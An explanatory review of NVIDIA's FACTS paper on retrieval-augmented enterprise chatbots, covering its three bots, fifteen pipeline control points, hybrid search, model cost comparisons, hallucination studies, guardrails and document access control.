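# NVIDIA's FACTS paper on building reliable enterprise chatbots with retrieval-augmented generation

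## What is the FACTS paper, and which chatbots is it based on?

An enterprise chatbot is a program that answers employees' questions using their company's documents. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA built three of them and what the team found difficult. Each chatbot uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to prompts. The team paired the LLM with a search system that finds relevant passages for it to use in its answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most of the paper is about getting RAG to work on a large company's untidy documents.

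Before LLMs, developers of company chatbots scripted the conversations in advance and trained the software on many variants of each question it should recognise. At best, the bot could copy out a passage it had found. Akkiraju and colleagues say this changed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An LLM can handle a question in ordinary language without being trained on variants of it, and can combine several passages into one coherent reply, but it does not come with the company's documents.

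### How RAG answers a question

One of the paper's sample questions is "Can I park overnight in HQ parking lots?" An LLM alone would struggle to answer it. NVIDIA's parking rules are presumably on internal pages that the makers of a general-purpose model could not access for training. Even if the training data included an old copy, the model would not reflect any changes to the rules made after training ended.

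The LLM will often answer anyway. It might confidently state that overnight parking requires a permit from security, since many companies have a rule like that. If NVIDIA has no such rule, this is a hallucination, which is a plausible statement by an LLM that is false or that its sources do not support. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hallucination as a response that "looks right but is incorrect". *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from NVIDIA, attributes hallucinations to the model lacking sufficient context. Support from sources matters because a guess about permits could be true, but the employee reading it has no way to tell it from a false one.

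One remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the company's own documents. Barnett and colleagues point out that the company then has to repeat the training whenever the documents change or a better base model becomes available. It also has to work out who may see which data, since all of it is now in one model. RAG leaves the model unchanged and puts the relevant text into the prompt.

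The work falls into two stages, the first of which happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to index and retrieve on their own. A page about the headquarters might yield one chunk on visitor badges, another on bicycle storage and another on parking after hours. A second, smaller kind of model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The chunks and their embeddings go into a vector database, which can return the chunks closest in meaning to a query. Chunk size is a judgement call. Barnett and colleagues note that chunks that are too small can't answer some questions, while chunks that are too long add noise to the answer.

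The second stage begins when the employee types the question. In many systems an LLM first rewrites it, so that "Can I park there overnight?" picks up the name of the building from earlier in the conversation. The same embedding model then turns the question into a list of numbers, q, and the database compares q with the embedding c of each candidate chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

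cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |c| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they become less related. The advantage over a plain keyword search is that a chunk such as "Vehicles left after midnight need a permit" can score well even if it shares no words with the question. The database returns the best-scoring chunks, up to a number the developers choose. Many systems then reorder these chunks and discard any that don't fit in the prompt. The LLM then receives the question and the remaining chunks and writes an answer from them, ideally with a link to the page.

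Grounding an answer means tying it to retrieved sources that support it. This gives the employee something to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If the facilities department changed the parking rule last week and the database still holds last month's page, an answer grounded in that page will be wrong.

### Authors and publication

The paper appeared in July 2024 on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review. Its arXiv page lists 38 authors. The lead author, Rama Akkiraju, is NVIDIA's vice president of AI for IT, according to the company. Akkiraju previously spent more than two decades at IBM, most recently as an IBM Fellow and chief technology officer of Watson AI Operations, a product that uses AI to manage companies' IT systems.

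The authors marked the paper as a submission to CIKM 2024, a conference on information and knowledge management run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but it does not seem to have been accepted. The contents list in ACM's *CIKM '24* (2024) is ordered by first author within each track, and there is no FACTS paper where Akkiraju's name would fall. The arXiv version still has the dummy ISBN from a manuscript template. Shukla and colleagues cited the paper as an arXiv preprint in October 2025. Seven of those twelve colleagues, including Akkiraju, also co-wrote the FACTS paper, so they would have known of a published version.

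Conference proceedings list only published papers, so they don't show whether reviewers rejected the FACTS paper or the team withdrew it. Rejection would not have been unusual. Bao, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *CIKM 2024 Program Chairs' Welcome*, report that the applied research track, where a paper of this sort would fit best, accepted 103 of 316 submissions. Either way, there is no sign that outside reviewers approved the paper's claims.

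### The three chatbots

NVIDIA's team built all three bots on one in-house platform, called NVBot. What the bots had to search differed enormously.

| Chatbot | Subject | Documents | Access control | State in July 2024 | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVInfo | Company-wide internal knowledge | About 500 million (over 7 TB) | Yes | Early-access testing | Can I park overnight in HQ parking lots? |
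| NVHelp | IT help and HR benefits | About 2,000 | Yes | In production | How to enroll in Employee Stock Purchase plan? |
| Scout | Financial earnings, from public sources | About 4,000 | No | In production | What are NVIDIA revenues for the past 3 years? |

Scout raised the fewest confidentiality concerns because it had no private information to leak. It answered from company news, blogs, earnings interviews and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, all of which are public. NVHelp used a small set of help articles and benefits pages. A team could review 2,000 of those by hand if necessary and correct any that were outdated.

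NVInfo had about 250,000 times as many documents as NVHelp. NVInfo's came from SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack, Confluence, ServiceNow, Jira and other systems. Its seven terabytes were spread over 500 million documents, an average of about 14 kilobytes each, which suggests that a large share were short items such as chat messages and tickets. Akkiraju and colleagues distinguish between authoritative content, such as HR resources and IT help articles, and what employees write on Slack or Microsoft Teams. This distinction matters for the parking question, because the official rule may be on a facilities page while the passage closest in meaning to the question is a Slack message from someone who has parked there overnight for years without getting a ticket.

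NVInfo also had the most confidential information to protect. Its sources included project documents and internal conversations, and employees had access to different ones, so the chatbot had to respect those permissions in every search. It was the only one of the three chatbots that the team had not put into production. The paper's lessons from everyday use therefore come from the other two, which had a few thousand documents each, while its findings on company-wide search and security come from a system still in testing. NVInfo later went into wider use, and Shukla and colleagues describe it as serving more than 30,000 employees.

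### What FACTS stands for

Akkiraju and colleagues sort their lessons under five headings, which they call the dimensions that a RAG chatbot must get right:

- Freshness (F): the chatbot should answer from the company's documents as they stand now.
- Architectures (A): developers should be able to swap in better models, databases and other parts as they appear, and to run several bots side by side.
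- Cost (C): commercial LLMs are expensive across many uses, and the large ones tend to be slower as well.
- Testing (T): someone has to check the answers, and check them again after every change to a prompt.
- Security (S): the chatbot should not show employees documents they have no right to open, or let sensitive data slip out in an answer.

The FACTS acronym has no letter for accuracy. The authors discuss most of it under freshness, the F, which therefore covers much more than keeping documents up to date. It includes their fifteen "control points", the stages of a RAG pipeline that developers can tune and that can fail.

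The FACTS paper claims three contributions: the FACTS framework, a set of control points with suggested remedies for each, and a comparison of large and small LLMs on accuracy and speed. Only the comparison rests on reported measurements, from about 245 questions in NVHelp's field. The framework and control points are drawn from practical experience. They can be valuable to someone building the same kind of chatbot, but readers have to take much of this material on trust.

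### Was it the first paper of its kind?

Akkiraju and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the "first paper of its kind" to give a holistic view of secure enterprise chatbots, with solutions as well as problems. They say they took inspiration for the control points from Barnett and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia, who had posted their paper six months earlier, in January 2024.

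Like the FACTS paper, the paper by Barnett and colleagues draws on three RAG systems. Cognitive Reviewer let PhD students ask questions about research papers they had uploaded. AI Tutor answered students' questions from 38 course documents, including videos, in a pilot with 200 students. For the third system, an experiment, the researchers indexed scientific papers from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions and answers prepared by experts, and ran 1,000 of the questions through the system. They give the number of papers as 4,017 in one place and 15,000 in another. An automatic grader checked the answers, and the researchers, who were not biomedical experts, then reviewed those it flagged and a sample of the others.

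Barnett and colleagues identified seven ways a RAG system can fail, four of which can be illustrated with the parking question. The LLM may answer even though no document contains the rule. The search may rank the document that contains it too low to return it. The right chunk may be retrieved but left out of the prompt. Or the rule may be in the prompt, but the LLM misses it among contradictory passages. The other three failures concern the reply, which may ignore the format the user asked for, be too general or too specific, or omit some of the available information. Barnett and colleagues sort failures by symptom, while NVIDIA's team sorts them by pipeline stage. Sorting by stage is probably more useful to an engineer who has to decide what to change.

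Akkiraju and colleagues also mention Wenqi Glantz's list of twelve RAG "pain points", and say that neither it nor the paper by Barnett and colleagues discusses complex queries, testing, document security or the need for flexible architectures. This is too strong a claim about Barnett and colleagues, who devote a section to testing. One of their two main conclusions is that developers can only validate a RAG system while it is running. They say less about security, mainly that RAG lets a company control which chunks a user can access. For questions that span several documents, they advise asking about each document separately. The FACTS paper goes well beyond this on both security and complex questions.

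Another precedent, *T-RAG* (Fatehkia, Lucas and Chawla, 2024), appeared in February 2024. It reported lessons from building and deploying a RAG system over an organisation's private documents, with data security among the main considerations. Barnett and colleagues had already called their work the first investigation of RAG from a software engineering perspective. That work was published in the proceedings of CAIN 2024, a conference on AI engineering, according to the reference list of the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

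NVIDIA's paper stands out for scale only because of NVInfo. The two bots in production searched collections no larger than the BioASQ one. Whether the paper is the first of its kind depends on how narrowly "kind" is defined. NVIDIA's team was at least five months too late to be the first to publish lessons from running RAG on an organisation's private documents. Theirs may well be the first single paper to cover freshness, architecture, cost, testing and security at a large company, but that definition is tailored to the paper's own contents.

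## How does the paper say to find the right information at an acceptable cost?

Akkiraju and colleagues put most of their advice on finding information into a table of fifteen control points, numbered roughly in the order that text passes through the system. C1 to C7 prepare the documents, C8 to C11 search them, C12 to C14 produce the answer, and C15 is monitoring. In condensed form:

| Control point | What can go wrong | Suggested remedy |
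|---|---|---|
| C1 Ingestion | Sheer volume; permissions that differ by role | Carry over access lists; keep processing additions, changes and deletions |
| C2 Parsing | Mixed formats, such as PDFs and slides | Parsers that keep a document's structure |
| C3 Metadata enrichment | Untidy, inconsistent data | Attach dates, titles, file names and keywords |
| C4 Embedding model | Limits of off-the-shelf models | Open-source or fine-tuned models |
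| C5 Metadata extraction by LLM | LLMs follow instructions unevenly | Same as C3 |
| C6 Chunking | Cuts at arbitrary points | Cut by section; summarise tables; test chunk sizes |
| C7 Storage | Volume; many collections to maintain | Split the index into parts; support keyword and vector search |
| C8 Query rephrasal | Good prompts are hard to write | Tools for dates and fiscal periods; agents for multi-part questions |
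| C9 Retrieval | Missed names; right document, wrong chunk | Hybrid search |
| C10 Reranking | Sources unequal in volume and authority | Weights for sources; a reranking model; company rules |
| C11 Consolidation | Sensitive text among the chunks | Remove those chunks |
| C12 Guardrails | LLMs follow instructions unevenly | Checks in the prompt and after the answer |
| C13 Answer generation | Getting the LLM's instructions right | Tailored prompts; smaller tasks; details about the user |
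| C14 Answer post-processing | Hallucinations; faulty citations | Guardrails; citations taken from the chunks' own records |
| C15 Monitoring | Hard to debug rephrasal and retrieval | Monitoring and evaluation tools; custom scripts |

### Preparing the documents (C1–C7)

Freshness in the ordinary sense depends on C1. When the facilities department edits its parking page, the ingestion software has to detect the change and replace the old chunks. Deletions are easier to overlook. If the department takes the page down and nobody removes its chunks from the database, the chatbot will keep quoting a rule that no longer exists.

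Akkiraju and colleagues don't explain how NVIDIA detected changes or how long a change took to reach a chatbot. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to detect changes, used in a system for staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Once a day, software compares a hash of each record (a short code computed from its content) with the hash saved earlier. It fetches only new or changed records and removes deleted ones from the index, so the cost of re-indexing depends on how much changed that day, not on the size of the collection. However, Argonne's collection has about 140,000 documents, and NVInfo's was more than 3,000 times larger.

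Parsing (C2) and chunking (C6) both need to preserve a document's structure. A chunk that reads "Revenue rose 12% from the previous quarter" is of little use without the heading that names the quarter. Scout's regulatory filings had a consistent layout, so the team split them by section and added the titles and subheadings to each chunk, which improved retrieval. They ran a grid search for chunk size, trying every combination of a set of candidate settings, but don't report which settings worked best or by how much.

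Control points C3 and C5 are hard to tell apart because the paper's table gives almost the same remedy for both, nearly word for word. Each row recommends adding dates, titles, file names and keywords, and extracting the keywords with either a standard language-processing library or an LLM. Because of this overlap, the paper's count of fifteen control points is slightly high.

At C4, the paper reports that fine-tuning the embedding model e5-large for Scout brought no significant improvement. An earlier NVIDIA project, ChipNeMo, had found that fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family on 3,000 automatically generated chip-design examples helped RAG. The FACTS paper gives no scores and doesn't say how much training data the team used. The team was collecting human-labelled examples to try again, so they evidently suspected the training data was the problem. It's also possible that e5-large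 was already good enough at financial English. Sainju and colleagues use a version of e5-large without mentioning any fine-tuning, and chose it because it copes well with unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Searching (C8–C11)

An employee's wording is often a poor search query. NVIDIA's fiscal year 2024 ended in January 2024, so a search for "last year's fourth quarter" could easily return the wrong report. At C8, prompts and date tools turn such phrases into the right fiscal period before the search begins.

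C9 deals with a weakness of vector search. The team noticed that vector databases are "not so good at handling matching entities", such as the names of people, places and companies. An embedding has a fixed number of entries, 1,024 in Argonne's case, however much detail the text contains, so the model has to compress the text and represents names poorly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes that a question calls for a location but can't tell similar locations apart. If NVIDIA had a Lot C and a Lot D with different rules, chunks about the two would have nearly identical embeddings, and the employee could get the rule for the wrong lot.

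Keyword search doesn't have this problem because it matches the words themselves. BM25, a standard method, scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) compared keyword and vector search on simple questions about named entities, where keywords would be expected to help most. An early vector retriever had the answer among its top 20 passages for 56.6% of questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for the two combined. Vector search still works better when the question and the text use different words.

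Those retrievers are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) traced it to rarer entities, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) still finds that retrievers do systematically worse on them. This matters for a company chatbot because a general-purpose embedding model has probably never seen the company's internal project names.

Hybrid search runs both searches and merges the results. The difficulty is that their scores aren't comparable: cosine similarity can't exceed 1, while BM25 scores have no fixed ceiling. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, avoid the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each document's position in each list:

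score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose the chunk with the official parking rule ranks 1st in the vector search and 8th in the keyword search. Its combined score is 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311. A chunk about parking at a conference ranks 2nd and 40th, so it scores 1/62 + 1/100 = 0.0261. The two chunks get almost the same score from the vector search, but the official rule scores higher overall because it ranks much higher in the keyword search.

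The 60 reduces the advantage of a single first place. Without it, a chunk ranked 1st in one list and missing from the other would score 1 and beat a chunk ranked 3rd in both, which would score 0.67. With it, the chunk ranked 3rd in both wins by 0.0317 to 0.0164. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study and found that the exact value hardly mattered. In their tests, fusion beat the best single system by roughly 4 to 5% on average.

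Akkiraju and colleagues don't name their fusion method, so NVIDIA may have used a different one. Sainju and colleagues use this formula with weights that depend on the question, so keyword search counts for more when someone asks for a specific value.

Reranking (C10) then reorders the shortlist. One tool for this is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing precomputed embeddings, so it's only practical for a few candidates, such as the 50 in Argonne's system. A cross-encoder scores only relevance, so it could still rank the Slack message from the employee who parks overnight without a ticket above the facilities page. To put the facilities page first, developers also need to give some sources more weight or write company policy into rules, as the paper suggests. The paper doesn't give the weights NVIDIA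 used.

### Answering and monitoring (C12–C15)

C11, C12 and C14 are mainly meant to limit leaks and hallucinations. In C13, the LLM writes the answer. For this step, the paper recommends writing prompts for the particular use, breaking up large tasks and, in some fields, telling the LLM about the user. An answer about HR benefits, for example, may well depend on the country where the employee works.

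When an answer is bad, developers need to know which stage caused the problem. For C15, Akkiraju and colleagues recommend recording how the system rephrased the question, which chunks it retrieved, how it ranked them and what the final prompt contained. A better LLM won't fix the answer if the parking rule never reached the prompt.

*From Logs to Faults* (2026), a study that tries to locate the faulty stage automatically, shows why the records matter. Two of the five open-source RAG systems it covers search their databases internally, without a call that an outside observer could log, so the researchers had to reconstruct the retrieved chunks from what those two passed to their rerankers.

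### Splitting a complex question

Some questions need more than one search. The paper's example is a question for Scout that requires it to compare NVIDIA's revenue across the four quarters of fiscal 2024 and explain what drove the changes. A single search might return three chunks about the fourth quarter and none about the second.

The team's solution was an agent, meaning an LLM that plans steps and calls tools. It decomposes the question into simpler ones, which here would be something like:

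- What was NVIDIA's revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2024? (And likewise for the other three quarters.)
- What reasons did the company give for the change in each quarter?

Each sub-question gets its own search. The agent then works out the differences and the LLM writes the commentary from the collected results. Akkiraju and colleagues show the design in a diagram but don't report how often it worked. NVIDIA's *Query Decomposition*, a public code example that may or may not resemble Scout's, gives the agent one tool for searching and another for arithmetic. The agent can keep splitting the question until it has enough information to answer. The arithmetic tool passes calculations to the LLM, so the results can be wrong even when the search has found the right figures.

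By 2026, agents could do much more than split a question at the start. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which the LLM can search, look for a phrase inside a document, open the document at a chosen line, and then decide whether to search again. On FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about company filings, the system answered 92% correctly, against 24% for conventional RAG. The same LLM got 94% when the researchers gave it the right page, so imperfect retrieval lowered the agent's accuracy by only about two percentage points.

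The agent was expensive, though, using about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge) per FinanceBench question, 7.8 times as many as a single search. Each of those questions also concerns only one document, so the test doesn't show that the agent could compare four quarterly reports. Suresh and colleagues say the agent struggled most with questions whose evidence is spread over many documents, which could be a problem for questions like Scout's.

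Splitting questions alone seems to help much less. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) had an LLM split every question into as many as four parts, even when the question didn't need it. This helped with some questions and hurt with others, and the average gain was not statistically significant. NVIDIA now leaves splitting off by default in its template for RAG systems and advises against it for simple factual questions. Suresh and colleagues likewise send simple questions to ordinary RAG and only complex ones to the agent, so an employee asking about parking doesn't have to wait for the agent to draw up a plan.

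### Do four of the stages matter most?

Akkiraju and colleagues write that metadata enrichment, chunking, query rephrasal and reranking have the most impact on answer quality. The natural way to show this is an ablation, which removes one part at a time and measures how much worse the system gets. The paper doesn't include one, or report the measurements the team must have had from its grid search.

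Later studies by others give very mixed results. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), which describes a system for setting up fluid simulations, seems to strongly support rephrasing queries. When the researchers stopped an LLM from expanding each query into several, the score fell from 75.6% to 25.9% on 30 test queries. But in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, adding both rewriting and reranking to hybrid search raised average accuracy only from 70.1% to 71.4%, and the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. That could be a bad trade for a company chatbot, since a confident answer about a parking rule that doesn't exist may be worse than no answer.

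The evidence on reranking is no clearer. Sainju and colleagues found that removing their cross-encoder reduced the share of essential facts in the answers by 32.8%, but they had an LLM score relevance in its place, so the drop partly reflects how poorly the LLM did that job. In *EGT-KG* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, reranking raised the score by 2.03 points when one LLM graded the answers and lowered it by 0.66 when another did, so the effect is probably small.

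The advice on metadata has stronger support. *SRAG* (2026) reports large gains from adding structured metadata as a whole, on questions that included financial ones like Scout's. Removing any single field made no significant difference, perhaps because the fields overlap. Chong found that matching questions to a document's table of contents and loading whole sections improved answers without extra LLM calls, which indirectly supports the FACTS paper's advice to respect section boundaries when chunking.

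The largest effect in Chong's experiment came from a step outside the paper's top four. After the LLM had written its answer, a second model listed the parts of the question, checked that the answer covered each one, and searched again for anything missing. On its own, this step raised average quality from 3.60 to 4.31 out of 5, more than any combination of the other features tested, but it also raised the response time from 78 to 169 seconds. The result suggests that the FACTS team may have underrated what happens after retrieval, though it doesn't refute their ranking, because Chong did not test rephrasal, reranking or metadata.

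The claim plausibly describes where the efforts of NVIDIA's engineers produced results, but it's doubtful as a general rule because the value of each stage depends so much on the documents, the questions and the rest of the system. Many developers evidently leave out some of these stages. Of the five systems in *From Logs to Faults*, which were chosen partly for their popularity, two rewrite queries, three rerank and one does neither.

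### One platform for many bots

The architecture (the A in FACTS) had to accommodate models and databases that were improving every few months, and departments across NVIDIA that were starting to build their own bots. Each bot would otherwise need its own login system, guardrails and monitoring, so the shared platform, NVBot, provides these once. Developers then choose the LLM, vector database, embedding model and agents for each bot. For example, Scout ran on an open-source vector database, while NVInfo used a commercial one that could enforce document permissions.

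Modular designs of this kind are now common. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Weeger, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from small services that a company can replace separately, though communication between them adds slight delays. But some parts are much harder to replace than others. Changing the LLM mostly requires testing the prompts again, while a new embedding model requires embedding every document again, because lists of numbers from two different models aren't comparable. Re-embedding would be trivial for NVHelp but a major project for NVInfo.

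When a company has several chatbots, employees have to know which one to ask. The paper's solution is a "switchboard", a company-wide chatbot that passes each question to a specialized one. A question about the stock purchase plan would go to NVHelp, and one about past revenues to Scout. Each team can then improve its own bot while employees use a single interface. The obvious risk is misrouting, since even a very good HR bot can't answer a question that was sent to Scout. Akkiraju and colleagues describe the switchboard as an emerging pattern that NVBot supports, and give no figures for how often it routes correctly. By 2025 NVInfo had a router, and the team found that a much smaller model could run it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for a later research agent also describes a router, but it sorts questions by how much research they need.

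### What did the answers cost?

The FACTS paper says little about actual costs. Besides the fees for commercial LLMs, it warns of hidden costs from teams trying out different models. NVIDIA's IT department therefore sends calls to outside LLMs through an internal gateway, which logs requests and responses for audits and helps the company manage its subscriptions and spending. Because the log contains any confidential text employees have sent, the department restricts access to it.

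The other way to save money is to use a cheaper model, such as an open one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Akkiraju and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with several open models, including Meta's Llama3-70B, on about 245 questions from NVHelp's field. They conclude that Llama3-70B "excels in several aspects of answer quality" with acceptable delays, and that open models in general come close to the large commercial ones.

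This is the paper's main empirical result, and it's hard to evaluate. The paper shows the results in a chart but gives no scores in the text, and it doesn't explain who or what graded the answers or what hardware the open models ran on. The test also had only 245 questions. If graders had marked 80% of the answers correct, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models could easily be luck.

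The paper also gives no prices, even in its section on cost. An open model has no fee per call, but the company has to buy or rent the chips to run it and pay for them even when nobody is asking questions. A busy chatbot can spread that expense over many answers. The paper gives no usage figures, so it is unclear whether NVHelp was busy enough to benefit.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this comparison. The paper recommends speeding up open models with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own software, and reports that this made them faster but doesn't give the size of the speedup. Companies that run their own models are likely to do so on NVIDIA's chips. *The Enterprise Guide to Building Intelligent AI Chatbots With RAG*, an NVIDIA marketing guide, predicts that businesses will rely on hundreds of AI assistants. NVIDIA's interest doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a good reason to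 want the numbers.

GPT-4 and Llama3-70B are now outdated, but the paper's general claim that companies can often use cheaper models has held up better than its evidence for that claim. Chong's experiment used two current models to write the answers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a Chinese lab that releases its models for download, and xAI's commercial grok-4.3. They averaged 4.05 and 4.03 out of 5, a difference easily explained by chance, although Chong had picked them for their similar ability. Suresh and colleagues compared two commercial models and found that the small GPT-5-mini matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FinanceBench, but Claude led by six points on their harder search test.

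## How does the paper propose to test answers, limit hallucination and protect documents?

Akkiraju and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the LLM's lack of company knowledge or to a badly tuned pipeline that retrieves the wrong chunks. In both cases the LLM is missing information, so the paper focuses mostly on better retrieval.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definitive answer. Even when it did, the models they tested got some questions wrong, and usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

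Retrieval also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Accuracy rose overall, so many of the extra answers were correct, but some were wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence. If so, a page about daytime parking could lead a model to confidently answer a question about overnight parking.

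It would help if the chatbot declined questions it was likely to get wrong. Joren and colleagues combined a model's confidence in its answer with a second model's assessment of whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%. None of the FACTS paper's fifteen control points covers declining to answer.

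### A real link beside a false claim

LLMs can invent references, so the paper advises developers to generate citations from the chunks' records rather than have the LLM write them. Each citation then links to a real page, but that page may not support the sentence next to it.

Suppose an employee asks about overnight parking, and the search returns a chunk that reads "Visitors may leave cars in Lot C overnight if reception has registered them." The LLM writes "Yes, you can park overnight in Lot C if you register at reception", and the software adds a link to the facilities page. The link is genuine, but the page doesn't cover employees. The link may do harm by giving the employee less reason to doubt the answer.

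*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) calls such answers "misgrounded" and reports many of them in AI tools for legal research. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion.

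LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The FACTS paper's method likewise guarantees only that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded answers, which cite real sources that do not support them, potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the error.

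### How often do RAG systems hallucinate?

The text of the FACTS paper gives no hallucination rate for any of the three chatbots, before or after the team applied its remedies. Other researchers have measured hallucination elsewhere, with widely varying results.

Magesh and colleagues tested the legal tools on 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on a third. All three did better than GPT-4 working without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is low partly because it often didn't answer fully.

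Those were 2024 products. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four LLMs, on questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. The best system overall, GPT-5 with keyword search, made only about 1.5% of its claims in error on data protection, but 20.1% of its answers there contained a faulty claim because each answer made about 18 claims.

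The same study partly supports the FACTS team's emphasis on retrieval. Switching from keyword search to an embedding model raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20.1% to 36.2% but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%. The better search method therefore depended on the LLM, which is awkward for a platform that lets developers swap either one.

Questions that contain a false assumption can be especially risky. On a separate set of questions drafted by a legal expert, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on 8 of 26 such questions about data protection, compared with 5 of 32 general ones. The numbers are small, but employees will ask questions like "Where do I collect my overnight parking permit?", which could lead the chatbot to name an office even if no such permit exists.

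Lawyers' questions are probably harder than most that NVHelp gets. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a closer comparison, a financial chatbot in actual use. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers as faulty in some way. Experts examined 434 of these and found hallucinations in 224, which gives an estimated rate of 21.9% across all the answers. The estimate assumes that the flagged answers the experts skipped were like those they examined, and that the unflagged ones contained no hallucinations.

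*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with about 2% of answers wrong even though the system had returned sources. But when the researchers asked about things missing from the knowledge base, which the systems should have declined to answer, individual systems answered between 0% and 98% of the questions.

These studies count different things, so their rates can't be averaged or applied to NVIDIA's chatbots. But they are a reason not to assume, without measurements, that the FACTS team's remedies brought hallucination close to zero.

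### From prompt rules to separate checks

NVInfo's guardrails were originally instructions in the LLM's prompt, but the team found that some LLMs didn't follow them consistently. This is a particular problem on NVBot, where developers can switch at any time to an LLM that may not follow the same instructions. The team therefore used NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, to move the guardrails into separate steps that check the question before the LLM receives it and the response after the LLM writes it.

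*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy between the user and the LLM. When a message arrives, an LLM first reduces it to a short standard description, such as "ask about parking". If the developers have written a script for that description, the software follows it. Otherwise, the LLM proposes the next step. The LLM then writes the reply. Developers can add checks on both the user's messages and the LLM's replies, and decide in ordinary code what happens when one fails, so a reply can be blocked before the user sees it.

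One of the checks, designed for RAG, gives an LLM the retrieved text and the answer and asks whether the text supports the answer. Rebedea and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of supported answers and subtly altered ones, and it was right about 80% of the time.

The check can still flag more good answers than bad ones, because most answers in a working chatbot should be supported. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, and the check is right 80% of the time on both kinds. It flags 80 of the 100 bad answers and 180 of the 900 good ones. It misses the other 20 bad answers, and more than two thirds of the answers it flags are fine. Models newer than those from 2023 probably do better, but false alarms will still add up when good answers greatly outnumber bad ones.

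Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. They also report that its three-step process took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain LLM call. The FACTS paper's section on cost does not mention these increases.

Separate checks work best when the problem is visible in the text, such as a phone number or a forbidden topic, but they can miss other problems. For example, a check that compares the answer with the retrieved chunks will pass a faithful summary of an outdated page.

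Many of these checks are also LLMs following a prompt, so they can be inconsistent too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that screen for harmful content. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the text being checked changed about 11% of the verdicts on questions and 8% of those on answers, and most of the changes were for the worse. The study didn't test NeMo Guardrails or rules about company data, but its result is still a reason to screen the employee's question before attaching documents. A check for factual support can't avoid the problem this way because it needs the documents.

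### Filtering before the LLM reads

No check on the text alone can tell whether the employee asking is allowed to know the answer. For that, the chatbot needs each document's access control list (ACL), the record of who may read it. A typical system uses it like this:

1. During ingestion, the software copies each document's ACL and attaches it to every chunk cut from that document.
2. When an employee logs in, the system looks up the groups the employee belongs to.
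3. The database searches only the chunks that the employee or one of those groups may read.
4. The LLM receives the best of those chunks and writes the answer.

The filter has to come before the LLM because an LLM combines its sources. If it receives a confidential chunk about a reorganisation, it can paraphrase the plan in its answer, and software can't reliably remove that information afterwards. Instructing the LLM not to reveal the chunk would rely on a prompt rule, which the NVInfo team had learned not to trust.

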